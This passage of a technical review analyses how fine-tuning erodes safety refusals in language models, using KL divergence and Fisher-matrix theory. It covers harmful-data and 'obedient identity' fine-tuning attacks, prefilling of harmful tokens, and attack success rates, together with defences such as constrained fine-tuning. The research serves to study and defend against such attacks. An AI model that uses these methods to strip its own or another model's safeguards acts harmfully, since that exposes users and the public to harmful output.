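The rank correlation between CAPO's estimates and the KL measured from samples was between 0.46 and 0.62. The researchers argue that CAPO only needs to rank updates correctly, since a developer can rescale the limit. This moderate correlation was evidently enough to catch the damaging updates, but it would not be enough for reporting a divergence in nats.

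Their theorem that reward never falls also gives little assurance at this scale. For responses of 1,024 tokens and a limit of 10⁻⁴, it rules out a fall in reward only if the predicted improvement in each update exceeds about 8,500 times the largest possible advantage.

As with a moving reference, limiting each update does not limit the total distance from the original reference. A hundred updates of 10⁻⁴ nats per token add up to about 0.01 nats per token if their directions are unrelated, and to about 1 nat per token if they all point the same way. Limiting the total requires a constraint on the divergence from the original reference.

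### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced such an anchor in 2017 to stop networks from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. *Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) estimates the diagonal of F once, on data from the old task, and adds a penalty to the new training loss:

(λ/2) Σ_i F_ii (θ_i − θ_ref,i)².

The penalty pulls each weight toward its old value like a spring whose stiffness is proportional to the weight's Fisher value. It is the quadratic approximation to λ · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) without the off-diagonal terms, so λ has the same role as β.

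A KL penalty requires a copy of the reference model in memory, about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion 16-bit parameters, and a forward pass through it for every batch. EWC takes twice the memory, about 28 gigabytes, because it stores a Fisher value for each reference weight as well as the weight itself. It uses less computation because it never runs the reference model during training and needs only one pass over the old data to collect squared scores.

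The saving reduces accuracy. The diagonal estimate depends on how the network represents the policy, as the figures of 0.047 and 0.092 nats for the same change showed. Doubling a and halving b in the model with logit ab leaves the policy unchanged, yet EWC with λ = 1 gives a penalty of 0.12. EWC also has the errors of the quadratic form, including a large underestimate of the KL divergence when fine-tuning weakens a confident refusal.

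Kunstner and colleagues note that other programmers have used the empirical Fisher when reimplementing EWC. For a model that refuses 99.9 percent of the time, computing the Fisher values this way on examples of refusals would make the penalty that protects refusal a thousand times too weak.

EWC has one advantage over a KL penalty when the new training data contain nothing like the old task. A KL penalty computed on the new prompts doesn't measure changes in how the model answers old ones, while EWC still penalizes changes to the weights that mattered for the old task. A developer who has kept some of the old prompts can compute the KL on those directly, which takes extra forward passes but avoids both the diagonal and the quadratic approximation.

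## Loss near aligned parameters and the erosion of refusals by fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune an aligned model for a task such as summarizing dialogues or solving mathematics problems. This can weaken the model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) began with a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that complied with none of the requests in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful prompts. After they fine-tuned it on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, it complied with 85.7 percent of the HEx-PHI requests. The fine-tuning took about 25 parameter updates, with a batch size of 20 and five passes through the data.

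Here the aligned model is the reference policy π_ref, and the fine-tuned model is π_θ. The quadratic approximation suggests that a small fine-tuning update harms refusals only if it moves the parameters in directions where the Fisher matrix, computed on harmful prompts, is large.

### Alignment loss as a KL divergence

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, divide alignment into skills, such as refusing dangerous requests or giving accurate medical advice. Each skill has a distribution D of prompts and ideal responses. They measure the damage from fine-tuning as the fall in the average log-probability that the model gives to those responses:

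loss = E_{(x,y) ∼ D}[ log π_ref(y | x) − log π_θ(y | x) ].

They assume that the aligned model already matches the ideal responses exactly. Averaging over D is then the same as averaging over the aligned model's own responses, so the loss becomes a forward KL:

loss = E_x[ KL(π_ref(· | x) ‖ π_θ(· | x)) ] ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ.

Both the KL and the Fisher matrix F use only prompts from the fine-tuning task, so a model can stay close to its reference on those prompts and still lose its refusals.

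No real model matches the ideal exactly, and the mismatch adds a first-order term. Suppose that the ideal is always to refuse a certain request and that the aligned model refuses 90 percent of the time. If fine-tuning changes the gap between the refusing and complying logits by δ, then

loss ≈ −0.1δ + 0.045δ².

If the gap shrinks by 0.1, the linear term adds 0.01 nats and the quadratic term only 0.00045. The KL from the aligned model contains only the quadratic term, so here it understates the harm by a factor of about 23. Widening the gap makes the model safer and the linear term negative, which lowers the loss, but the KL rises just as it does when the gap narrows. The KL measures how much the aligned behaviour has changed, which equals the harm only if that behaviour was already ideal.

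Springer and colleagues use a weaker assumption in an appendix, that the loss is at least ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ − C‖Δθ‖³ for every small step, where C is a constant. This still rules out a linear term, because any nonzero linear term is negative for steps in some direction and outweighs the other two terms when the step is small enough. The theory therefore still requires the aligned model to be at a local optimum for each skill.

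### Random changes and safety basins

Springer and colleagues show that an update of length η in a random direction has an expected loss of η² tr(F)/(2n), where n is the number of parameters and tr(F) is the sum of F's eigenvalues. Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters has ten directions with a Fisher value of 100 and zero curvature in all others. A step of length 0.1 along one of the ten gives a loss of 0.5 nats, while a step of the same length in a random direction gives about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ nats on average.

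Experiments that perturb a model's weights at random are consistent with this prediction. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of aligned models in random directions and measured how often harmful prompts succeeded. Around each model they found a region that was as safe as the model itself, which they called a safety basin, and larger models had wider basins. This surprised them because fine-tuning breaks refusals easily, which had suggested that small changes to an aligned model's weights would sharply reduce its safety.

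A basin that is wide in random directions can still be narrow in others. *AsFT* (2025) studied Llama-2-7B along chosen directions. The model stayed safe over a long distance along the alignment direction, which is the difference between the aligned and unaligned weights. It stayed safe over a much shorter distance along the part of the harmful fine-tuning direction that is perpendicular to the alignment direction. The paper therefore calls the basin narrow.

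*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmful data moves a model out of the basin, while a mixture of harmful and safe data can keep it inside. It also describes VISAGE, a score that averages safety over 100 random directions. Models with higher scores needed more harmful data before their alignment broke. This correlation can arise even though random directions almost never point towards a sensitive one, because each has a tiny component along the sharp directions, which account for most of tr(F). A model with gentler sharp directions therefore also has a wider basin in random ones.

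The basin's flat floor also depends on what researchers measure. In the earlier example of a model that refuses 99.9 percent of the time, the gap between the two logits is 6.9. If training narrows this gap at a steady rate, the refusal rate is still 98 percent at a gap of 4, then falls to 88 percent at 2 and 50 percent at zero. A steady change in the logits therefore looks like a long period of safety followed by a sudden collapse in the refusal rate.

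### How a fine-tuning path can bend towards refusals

Springer and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3 percent of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3 percent had little effect. Fine-tuning gradients are not random, and if the gradient points partly along such sensitive directions from the start, the model moves along them in proportion to the training time t and the loss grows as t². Springer and colleagues are mainly concerned with the less obvious case in which the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to every sensitive direction.

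For this case they define an Alignment Instability Condition with three parts. First, the Fisher matrix on the skill's prompts has a few large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and the others sum to at most ε. The eigenvectors of the large eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace. Second, the component of the fine-tuning gradient g in that subspace has a length of at most ε. Third, if P projects onto the subspace and ∇g is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss,

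‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ.

The vector ∇g g gives the change in the gradient g as the model moves along g, so the third part requires the path to bend into the sensitive subspace.

A model with two parameters shows the effect. Let s be its position in the sensitive direction (a single number here, not the score), and let u be a parameter that matters only for the new task. Both start at zero.

safety loss = ½λs², fine-tuning loss = au + cus.

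At the start, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss is a in the direction of u and zero in the direction of s, so a check at that moment finds no conflict with safety. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

du/dt = −(a + cs), ds/dt = −cu.

Early in training, s is small, so u ≈ −at. Then ds/dt ≈ act, which gives s ≈ ½act². Substituting this into the safety loss gives

safety loss ≈ λa²c²t⁴/8.

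With a = c = 1 and λ = 100, the safety loss is 0.00125 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.32 at t = 0.4. Doubling the training time roughly doubles the progress on the task and multiplies the safety loss by 16. The exact solution is s = (a/c)(cosh(ct) − 1), and at t = 1 it gives a safety loss 18 percent higher than the fourth-power formula does.

### Checking the fourth-power law

In the toy model, γ = √λ · ac, so the safety loss is γ²t⁴/8. In the main-text corollary of Springer and colleagues, the loss grows as λγ²t⁴. This counts λ twice, because their definition of γ already contains F^½. Their appendix proof gives γ²t⁴, which agrees with the toy model. The extra λ would be correct if γ measured the bend without the Fisher weighting, as it does in the informal summary at the start of their paper.

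The law also needs time to take hold. They prove that the Fisher-weighted distance travelled in the sensitive subspace is at least

½γt² − εt − O(t³).

This bound is zero or negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ, so it guarantees nothing before then. Adding a term bs to the toy fine-tuning loss, with b positive, shows why. Then s ≈ −bt + ½act², and the two terms cancel at t = 2b/(ac), when the safety loss returns to almost zero. With ε = b, the formula 2ε/γ gives 2b/(√λ · ac), which is ten times too early when λ = 100. The appendix multiplies ε by the square root of F's largest eigenvalue, which makes the formula give the correct time. If the initial overlap is large compared with the bend, the bound might become useful only after the model has left the region where the quadratic approximation holds.

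The proof has a more serious gap. Its lower bound on the loss is the quadratic form, which is of order t⁴, minus a remainder of order t³. When t is small, the remainder can be much larger than the quadratic form, so the result does not guarantee any loss early in training.

The fourth power itself survives a more careful calculation, but its coefficient changes. Let z be the logits on the safety prompts and J their Jacobian. If the initial gradient leaves these logits unchanged to first order, then Jg = 0 and the logits change by

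½t² ( J∇g g + gᵀ(∇²z)g ).

The KL is about half the variance of this change, so it grows as t⁴. The condition on γ covers only J∇g g, which arises because the path bends. The other term comes from the curvature of the network's outputs and can cancel the first.

Changing the toy safety loss to ½λ(s − ku²)² shows the cancellation. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same, so the instability condition still holds. But along the path s − ku² ≈ (½ac − ka²)t², which is zero when k = c/(2a). The safe region then curves with the path, and the model stays inside it. When k = −c/(2a), the loss is four times the original toy loss. Springer and colleagues partly recognize this in another appendix, where the law holds for a rotating subspace only if γ exceeds a constant that depends on the rotation. The claim in their main text that degradation under the condition is "structurally inevitable" is therefore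 too strong.

Some defences project each update away from a fixed sensitive subspace. This works perfectly in the original toy model, because s stays at zero. In the curved version, s also stays at zero, but s − ku² changes by −ka²t², so the loss again grows as t⁴. As Springer and colleagues warn, a fixed projection fails if the sensitive directions turn as the model moves, so they recommend methods that track those directions.

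### Testing the overlap with sensitive directions

To test the theory, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven datasets. They trained each model with full fine-tuning and with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank addition to each matrix. A language model judge rated the models' responses to 520 harmful requests from AdvBench on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

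| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | LLaMA, full | Qwen, LoRA | LLaMA, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (dialogue summaries) | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 random examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), 100 random examples | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 selected examples | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
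| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful examples | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

The selected Alpaca examples look harmless, but earlier researchers picked them because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. Springer and colleagues conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but two of the LLaMA runs with LoRA had harmfulness scores of 1.10, down from 1.11 before training.

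For each fine-tuned model they computed an *overlap score*. They used a random projection to reduce the change in each weight matrix to a vector v of 4,096 numbers. The score is vᵀFv, where F is a Fisher matrix in the same projected space, computed from 100 safe responses in the BeaverTails dataset. Apart from a factor of ½, this is the quadratic approximation to the KL, taken one weight matrix at a time and ignoring interactions between matrices.

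They also report that the eigenvalues of F fall steeply, as the instability condition requires. Part of this decline is automatic, because 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. A low-rank F also doesn't imply that the sensitive directions serve only safety. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) argues against a separate safety subspace and notes earlier findings that freezing safety-critical parameters during fine-tuning did not preserve safety. If the same directions also serve useful skills, an ordinary task may move the parameters along them from the first update, without the path having to bend toward them.

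With full fine-tuning, the overlap score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the benign ones. The bad medical and financial advice had scores similar to those of the openly harmful examples, and the three benign datasets scored much lower. The exception was the selected Alpaca set, which made both models much more harmful but did not score clearly higher than the benign datasets. Springer and colleagues suggest that projection noise or the variety of the Alpaca examples may explain this. The selected Alpaca set is the only dangerous dataset whose answers are harmless, so it was the case the theory most needed to explain.

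The score also did not clearly track harmfulness under LoRA. They suggest that LoRA changes the model's leading directions, which would make a Fisher matrix computed before training less relevant, and that the score misses second-order bending in the path of the weights. The second explanation is weaker, because the score uses the final change in the weights, which already includes any bending along the way. A better candidate is the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights, which no quadratic form at the starting point can capture.

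They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance from only the fine-tuning data and a stored Fisher matrix. But computing it requires the weight change, so a developer must train the model first. The score could still help screen models before a safety evaluation.

None of these experiments tested the t⁴ rate, because they compared only finished models. A direct test would record the KL on harmful prompts after each of the first few updates and check whether doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. A multiple of 4 would indicate overlap from the start, or some curvature outside the sensitive subspace. Any period in which the law holds may be very short. Guo and colleagues found that a model aligned with DPO complied with 67.0 percent of harmful requests after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 67.9 percent after 5,000, so nearly all the damage occurred within the first 100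 examples.

### What the safety Fisher measures

Guo and colleagues measured the Fisher matrix before and after both safety training and benign fine-tuning. They computed it separately for each weight matrix and used its largest eigenvalue as a measure of sharpness. They used 100 harmful prompts paired with refusals to measure sharpness for safety and, for comparison, 100 questions from SciQ, a science test, paired with correct answers.

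In the original instruction-tuned model, the Fisher information matrix for safety was more concentrated than the one for science. Its largest eigenvalues made up 49.1 percent of the sum of the top 64, compared with 27.1 percent for science.

Safety training flattened the safety Fisher, reducing the largest eigenvalue in most layers by a factor of about 100.

Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then made the last layer sharper again. In the output matrix of that layer's feed-forward block, the largest safety eigenvalue rose by a factor of 11.2 and the science eigenvalue by a factor of 1.2. The middle layers continued to flatten.

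These measurements use the empirical Fisher, with refusals from a dataset as the targets. The 100 harmful prompts came from the same dataset of about 10,000 examples that was used for safety training. Safety training raises the probability of those particular refusals, which shrinks their gradients even if the policy's true curvature changes less.

A two-way choice between refusing and complying shows the size of the possible distortion. The probabilities below are illustrative.

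| Stage | Probability of the refusal | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.0100 |
| After safety training | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| After benign fine-tuning | 0.9665 | 0.032 | 0.0011 |

The empirical Fisher falls by a factor of 100 and then rises by a factor of 11, matching the measurements, while the true Fisher falls by a factor of 9 and then rises by a factor of 3. The hundredfold flattening probably reflects, in part, how well the model had learned its training refusals, and the later sharpening may reflect its forgetting them.

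The concentration in the original model has a similar alternative explanation. Refusals tend to use much the same words, while answers to science questions vary more. The gradients of refusals therefore point in similar directions, and their average adds one large eigenvalue to the empirical Fisher. This contribution disappears under the model's own distribution, where the average gradient is zero.

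The distortion does not easily explain why only the last layers became sharper, because a general loss of confidence in refusals should also raise the gradients in earlier layers. Sampling each model's targets from the model itself, on harmful prompts it was not trained on, would show how much of the pattern remains.

Some flattening should be real, because the true Fisher is also small where a policy is confident. This is a problem for any prediction from the aligned model's Fisher matrix, because the instability condition requires that matrix to have large eigenvalues, while the measurements suggest that safety training makes them smaller. Refusals can still collapse because the curvature grows as the model becomes less confident, as in the earlier refusal example. A flat centre with steep sides is also consistent with the safety basins.

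### Whether fine-tuning erases refusals or overrides them

Guo and colleagues conclude that benign fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the last step, which turns that recognition into a refusal. The best evidence is that a few safety examples restore refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, training on 10 safety examples reduced the success rate of harmful requests to zero. After fine-tuning on 5,000 benign examples, reaching zero took 50 safety examples.

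Even without further training, beginning each response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one Llama model and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another that had received more safety training. These results fit the routing explanation, though either a well-aligned model or one that refuses too readily could have an attack success rate of zero. The multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of general ability would probably not reveal excessive refusals.

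General ability did not recover in the same way. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples reduced one Llama model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 66.5 to 30.6 percent, and the safety examples raised it only to 32.7. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes capability loss as typically gradual and recoverable, and safety loss as potentially sudden and catastrophic. Refusals can be lost suddenly, but here they were easier to restore than general ability.

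They also copied internal activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one. Replacing the state after the final layer, at the first position of the response, restored 96.9 percent of the aligned model's preference for refusal over compliance. They conclude that the final layer causes the change. The result is weaker evidence than it appears, because they computed this preference from that same state, using only a normalization and the output matrix. Replacing the state would therefore restore nearly 100 percent of the preference for almost any change in behaviour, whichever layer it began in.

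Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage comes from examples whose gradients conflict with safety. They ranked the Alpaca examples with two published methods and trained on the 100 with the least conflict. With the first method, 52.7 to 54.6 percent of harmful requests still succeeded, compared with 63.4 to 83.0 percent after training on random examples. With the second, 61.8 to 70.6 percent succeeded, and for one model the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones.

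Filtering examples by their initial gradients is therefore unreliable protection. This is what the bending argument predicts, but it does not confirm the argument, because the least conflicting examples in a dataset may still overlap with sensitive directions at the start, and 25 updates at a high learning rate may take the model far beyond any local approximation. In the run that ended at 85.7 percent, the MMLU score also fell by 14 points, which suggests a large change in the policy. Safety failed more selectively in a comparable Qwen2.5-7B run, where the success rate of harmful requests rose from zero to 72.4 percent while the MMLU score fell by only 3 points.

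LoRA slowed the damage in these experiments. For the Llama model with the most safety training, full fine-tuning raised the success rate to 59.6 percent after 100 examples and 67.6 percent after 5,000, while LoRA raised it to 11.0 and 31.2 percent. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), which steers training toward flat regions of the loss, helped less than LoRA, with rates of 42.1 percent after 100 examples and 49.4 percent after 5,000.

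### Measuring the drift in activations

Both Fisher analyses describe changes in the model's weights. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) instead describes changes in the activation h, the vector from which the last layer computes the logits. The paper studies the loss of general abilities during fine-tuning, not the loss of refusals, but the same formula applies to any prompt.

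If W_U is the output matrix, a change Δh in the activation changes the logits by W_UᵀΔh. Substituting this into the quadratic form for logits gives

KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) ≈ ½ Δhᵀ ( W_U F_z W_Uᵀ ) Δh,

where F_z is the Fisher matrix of the logits at the reference policy. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, the matrix in brackets has only about 17 million entries. A developer can measure Δh by running both models on the same text, so the formula avoids any linear approximation of the layers below. It still approximates the softmax, treats one next-token position at a time, and assumes that fine-tuning leaves W_U unchanged.

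Chen and colleagues use the formula to ask how far the activation can move before the model's most probable token changes. Each pair of tokens has a boundary at which their logits are equal. The researchers combine the quadratic form with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to derive a KL threshold below which the activation cannot cross any of these boundaries.

For a choice between two tokens, the threshold is ½p(1 − p)m², where p is the probability of the preferred token and m is the gap between the logits. For the model that refuses 99.9 percent of the time, this quadratic estimate is 0.024 nats, whereas the true KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) at the boundary is 2.76 nats, so the threshold is more than 100 times stricter than necessary.

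They also propose why fine-tuning moves activations in particular directions rather than at random. A model represents more features than its activations have dimensions, so it stores them in almost perpendicular directions. Narrow training data make some features constantly appear together, and the model may merge them. A later prompt that involves only one of these features then also activates the others, which pushes the activation towards the tokens linked to them. This could supply the structure that the random-update model lacks, but their experiments do not track individual features merging inside a language model.

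Adding a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning limits the drift at some expense to the new task. Chen and colleagues calculate that for a training target y*, the best policy under the penalty is approximately

π_θ = ( e_{y*} + β π_ref )/(1 + β),

where e_{y*} puts all the probability on the target. At β = 1, a target to which the reference gives a probability of 0.001 therefore rises to about 0.5. This formula is exact for forward KL, whereas they write the penalty as a reverse KL. Solving the reverse-KL problem exactly for a two-way choice gives only 0.18, so the conflict with the new task is greater than their formula suggests. The conflict arises because the penalty and the training target apply to the same prompt. A penalty computed on separate harmful prompts would not dilute the targets in this way.

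In their experiments, a KL penalty also did little to keep activations on the right side of the boundaries. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on three tasks and counted how many competing tokens moved ahead of the correct token during fine-tuning, using a separate set of general benchmarks. The KL penalty changed this count by less than 1 percent on every task. Their own method, AEGIS, which directly penalizes changes in the margins between tokens, reduced it by 24 to 33 percent. Many of these crossings involve tokens that were never likely to be the model's first choice, so the count is a much looser measure of harm than a lost refusal.

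## Measured divergences between base, aligned and fine-tuned models

### Where in a response alignment changes the policy

Alignment training changes the start of a response to a harmful request much more than the rest. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured this on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B and their aligned chat versions. They took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI and used a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to write a harmful answer to each. At every position k in these answers they computed the token KL

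KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_{<k}) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_{<k}) ),

where x is the request and y_{<k} is the part of the answer before position k. For both pairs of models, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later.

These values show how the two policies differ in contexts that the aligned model rarely reaches. After the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned model continues it much as the base model would. The values do not sum to a sequence KL in either direction, because neither model generated the answers.

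Two further tests support this reading. When Qi and colleagues made the base models begin their responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent for Llama and from 85.4 to 1.0 percent for Gemma. When they gave the aligned Llama model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1 percent of the time, rising to 57.0 percent with 40 tokens.

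One suggested explanation for the pattern is the training data. People who write example responses do not write refusals that begin with harmful instructions. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses the policy generates, and a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never generates a harmful opening.

The KL-penalized objective does not itself favor shallow alignment. Suppose that only safe answers earn reward, that β is small, and that the base model, after beginning a harmful answer, switches to a safe one 1 time in 100. After the same opening, the optimal policy always switches, so its KL divergence from the base model over the rest of the response is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. The further a harmful answer has gone, the less often the base model would switch and the larger this remaining divergence becomes. The measured divergence instead falls with depth, so its profile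 probably reflects where training drew its samples.

The divergence between aligned and base models is also concentrated in early tokens outside safety. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) takes responses from the chat version of Llama 2 and sorts their tokens into three groups by how highly the base model ranks each token at its position. Qi and colleagues summarize its finding as a difference between aligned and base models that vanishes as the response grows longer. Rank is a coarser measure than KL. If the base model gives its top-ranked token a probability of 0.51 and the aligned model gives it 0.99, the rank does not change, but the token KL of the aligned model from the base model is 0.62 nats. If two tokens at 0.51 and 0.49 swap places, the rank changes, but the KL is 0.0008 nats.

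Qi and colleagues raised the aligned Llama model's token KL from the base model at later positions by fine-tuning it further on 256 harmful requests. Half the time, they placed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The success rate of attacks that began the model's answer with five harmful tokens fell from 42.1 to 2.8 percent, while the model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent.

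*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures depth differently, by how strongly a model suppresses each token of an unsafe response. Averaged over three models, suppression between positions 20 and 100 was 3.3 after standard DPO and 9.0 after a staged training method. Standard DPO therefore had some effect at depth. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model can represent harm internally even when its outputs change little. When the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn were inserted into the middle of a response, the model's internal activations separated harmful from harmless text more clearly the further the response had gone.

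### Constraining the first tokens during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmful examples also changes the opening tokens most. Qi and colleagues trained the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The rate of harmful responses to HEx-PHI rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two updates, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six. They also sampled responses from the fine-tuned model and computed KL(π_θ ‖ π_aligned) at each position. The KL was much larger at early positions than at later ones. Here the per-position values do add up to the reverse sequence KL, because the prefixes come from the model in the first argument.

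Their defence slows training on tokens whose probability has already risen. For each target token, let r be its probability under the model in training divided by its probability under the aligned model. Its loss is

(2/β_t) log( 1 + r^(−β_t) ),

where β_t is a constant chosen for position t. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

w = 2/(1 + r^(β_t)).

At the start of training r = 1, so w = 1 and training proceeds as usual. When a token is ten times as likely as under the aligned model, w is 0.89 if β_t = 0.1, 0.48 if β_t = 0.5 and 0.02 if β_t = 2. Qi and colleagues set β_t to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They also derive the loss from a reinforcement-learning objective in which β_t sets the strength of a token-level KL penalty.

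Because w starts at 1 for every value of β_t, the constraint has no effect on the first update. The researchers therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates (warm-up). The table gives the percentage of HEx-PHI requests that the Llama model answered harmfully after each kind of fine-tuning. The "obedient identity" attack teaches the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient.

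| Fine-tuning data | Standard | Standard with warm-up | Constrained | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 29.1 | 4.6 |
| Obedient identity | 79.5 | 44.8 | 69.6 | 8.1 |
| SamSum (summaries) | 23.4 | 3.8 | 23.1 | 3.2 |
| SQL (database queries) | 15.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 3.3 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 |

The constraint and the warm-up are both necessary against the two attacks. On the benign datasets, warm-up alone removes nearly all the damage, so those results are weak evidence for the constraint. They suggest that a few large early updates cause the damage. Ten ordinary updates on SamSum raised the harmful rate to 22.1 percent, and more than 600 raised it only to 25.5 percent. Qi and colleagues hypothesize that the aligned model assigns high probability to replies that open with phrases such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!",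 while the new examples begin directly with the answer. The resulting large gradients at the first positions may also disrupt the refusals that begin there.

Compared with standard fine-tuning, the constraint lowered SamSum and SQL scores slightly and mathematics scores more. GSM8K accuracy rose from 25.5 to 37.4 percent with the constraint and to 41.7 percent without it, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain. Where the constraint is applied also matters. With β_t = 2 at every token, only 0.5 percent of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but GSM8K accuracy fell to 2.1 percent. With β_t = 0.1 at every token, 86.2 percent of harmful requests succeeded. Results on Gemma were similar for the attacks, but benign fine-tuning hardly weakened its refusals even without the constraint.

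### Divergence as a predictor of forgetting

A developer who trains a model on a new task usually cannot test everything the model could do before. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) report in *RL's Razor* that the new task is enough to estimate the loss of old abilities, which follows KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), the forward KL from the model before fine-tuning, averaged over the new task's prompts.

They established this mostly on a small image classifier, where they could do hundreds of training runs and compute the KL exactly. They first trained a network on two tasks: recognizing items of clothing, and naming any digit with the same parity as a handwritten digit. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all counted as correct. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. For each candidate predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve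 and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher values on the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

The Fisher-weighted distance is close to the quantity that elastic weight consolidation penalizes. Although it uses data from the old task, it predicts forgetting of that task much worse than a KL divergence measured on the new task does. Forward KL predicts forgetting only slightly better than reverse KL.

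The relationship is weaker for language models, with an R² of 0.71 compared with 0.96 for the classifier. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in their approximate measurements of KL and accuracy. Lambert quotes the 0.96 figure in his lecture without saying that it comes from the classifier.

The language-model experiments compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. Six general benchmarks, including MMLU and the programming test HumanEval, measured old abilities. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. The researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between new-task accuracy and old abilities. As reinforcement learning improved the new task, the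 old scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old abilities, most severely in mathematics.

Several controls support the view that the learned policy, not the training algorithm, determines forgetting. In the digit task, two arbitrary ways of labelling the images gave different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but forgetting plotted against KL fell on the same curve for both. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Supervised fine-tuning on "oracle" labels, which were always correct and otherwise as close as possible to the original policy, caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

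The digit task also shows that supervised labels can add divergence that isn't needed for accuracy. The original network spreads its probability roughly evenly over the five correct digits. If the new label for every even digit is 0, a network that learns these labels has a reverse KL of about ln 5, or 1.6 nats, from the original, and the forward KL grows without limit as the probabilities of the other four digits approach zero. A policy that kept all five answers would be just as accurate.

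Song Lai and colleagues reported at about the same time that reinforcement learning forgets less, but attributed this to its use of wrong answers as negative examples. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation on the chemistry task with four methods. A version of reinforcement learning that learned only from its own correct answers behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, a preference method that trains on other models' right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Whether the model generated its own training data therefore mattered more than whether it saw wrong answers. Lambert also cites *Retaining by Doing*, a 2025 study that, judging by its title, attributes reduced forgetting to training on the model's own samples.

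Their theoretical explanation is less secure. They prove that, under suitable conditions, policy-gradient training with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the fully correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting point. The proof treats each update as an exact or nearly exact fit to the policy's own correct answers, but ordinary training takes small gradient steps. In the three-response example, suppose B and C are correct and A is wrong. The closest fully correct policy keeps B twice as likely as C, but exact gradient ascent on the expected reward, with the three logits as parameters, favours whichever correct answer is already ahead. When accuracy reaches 98 percent, B has about 90 percent of the probability and C about 8 percent. The reverse KL is then 1.28 nats, slightly above the 1.10 nats of the closest policy with the same accuracy.

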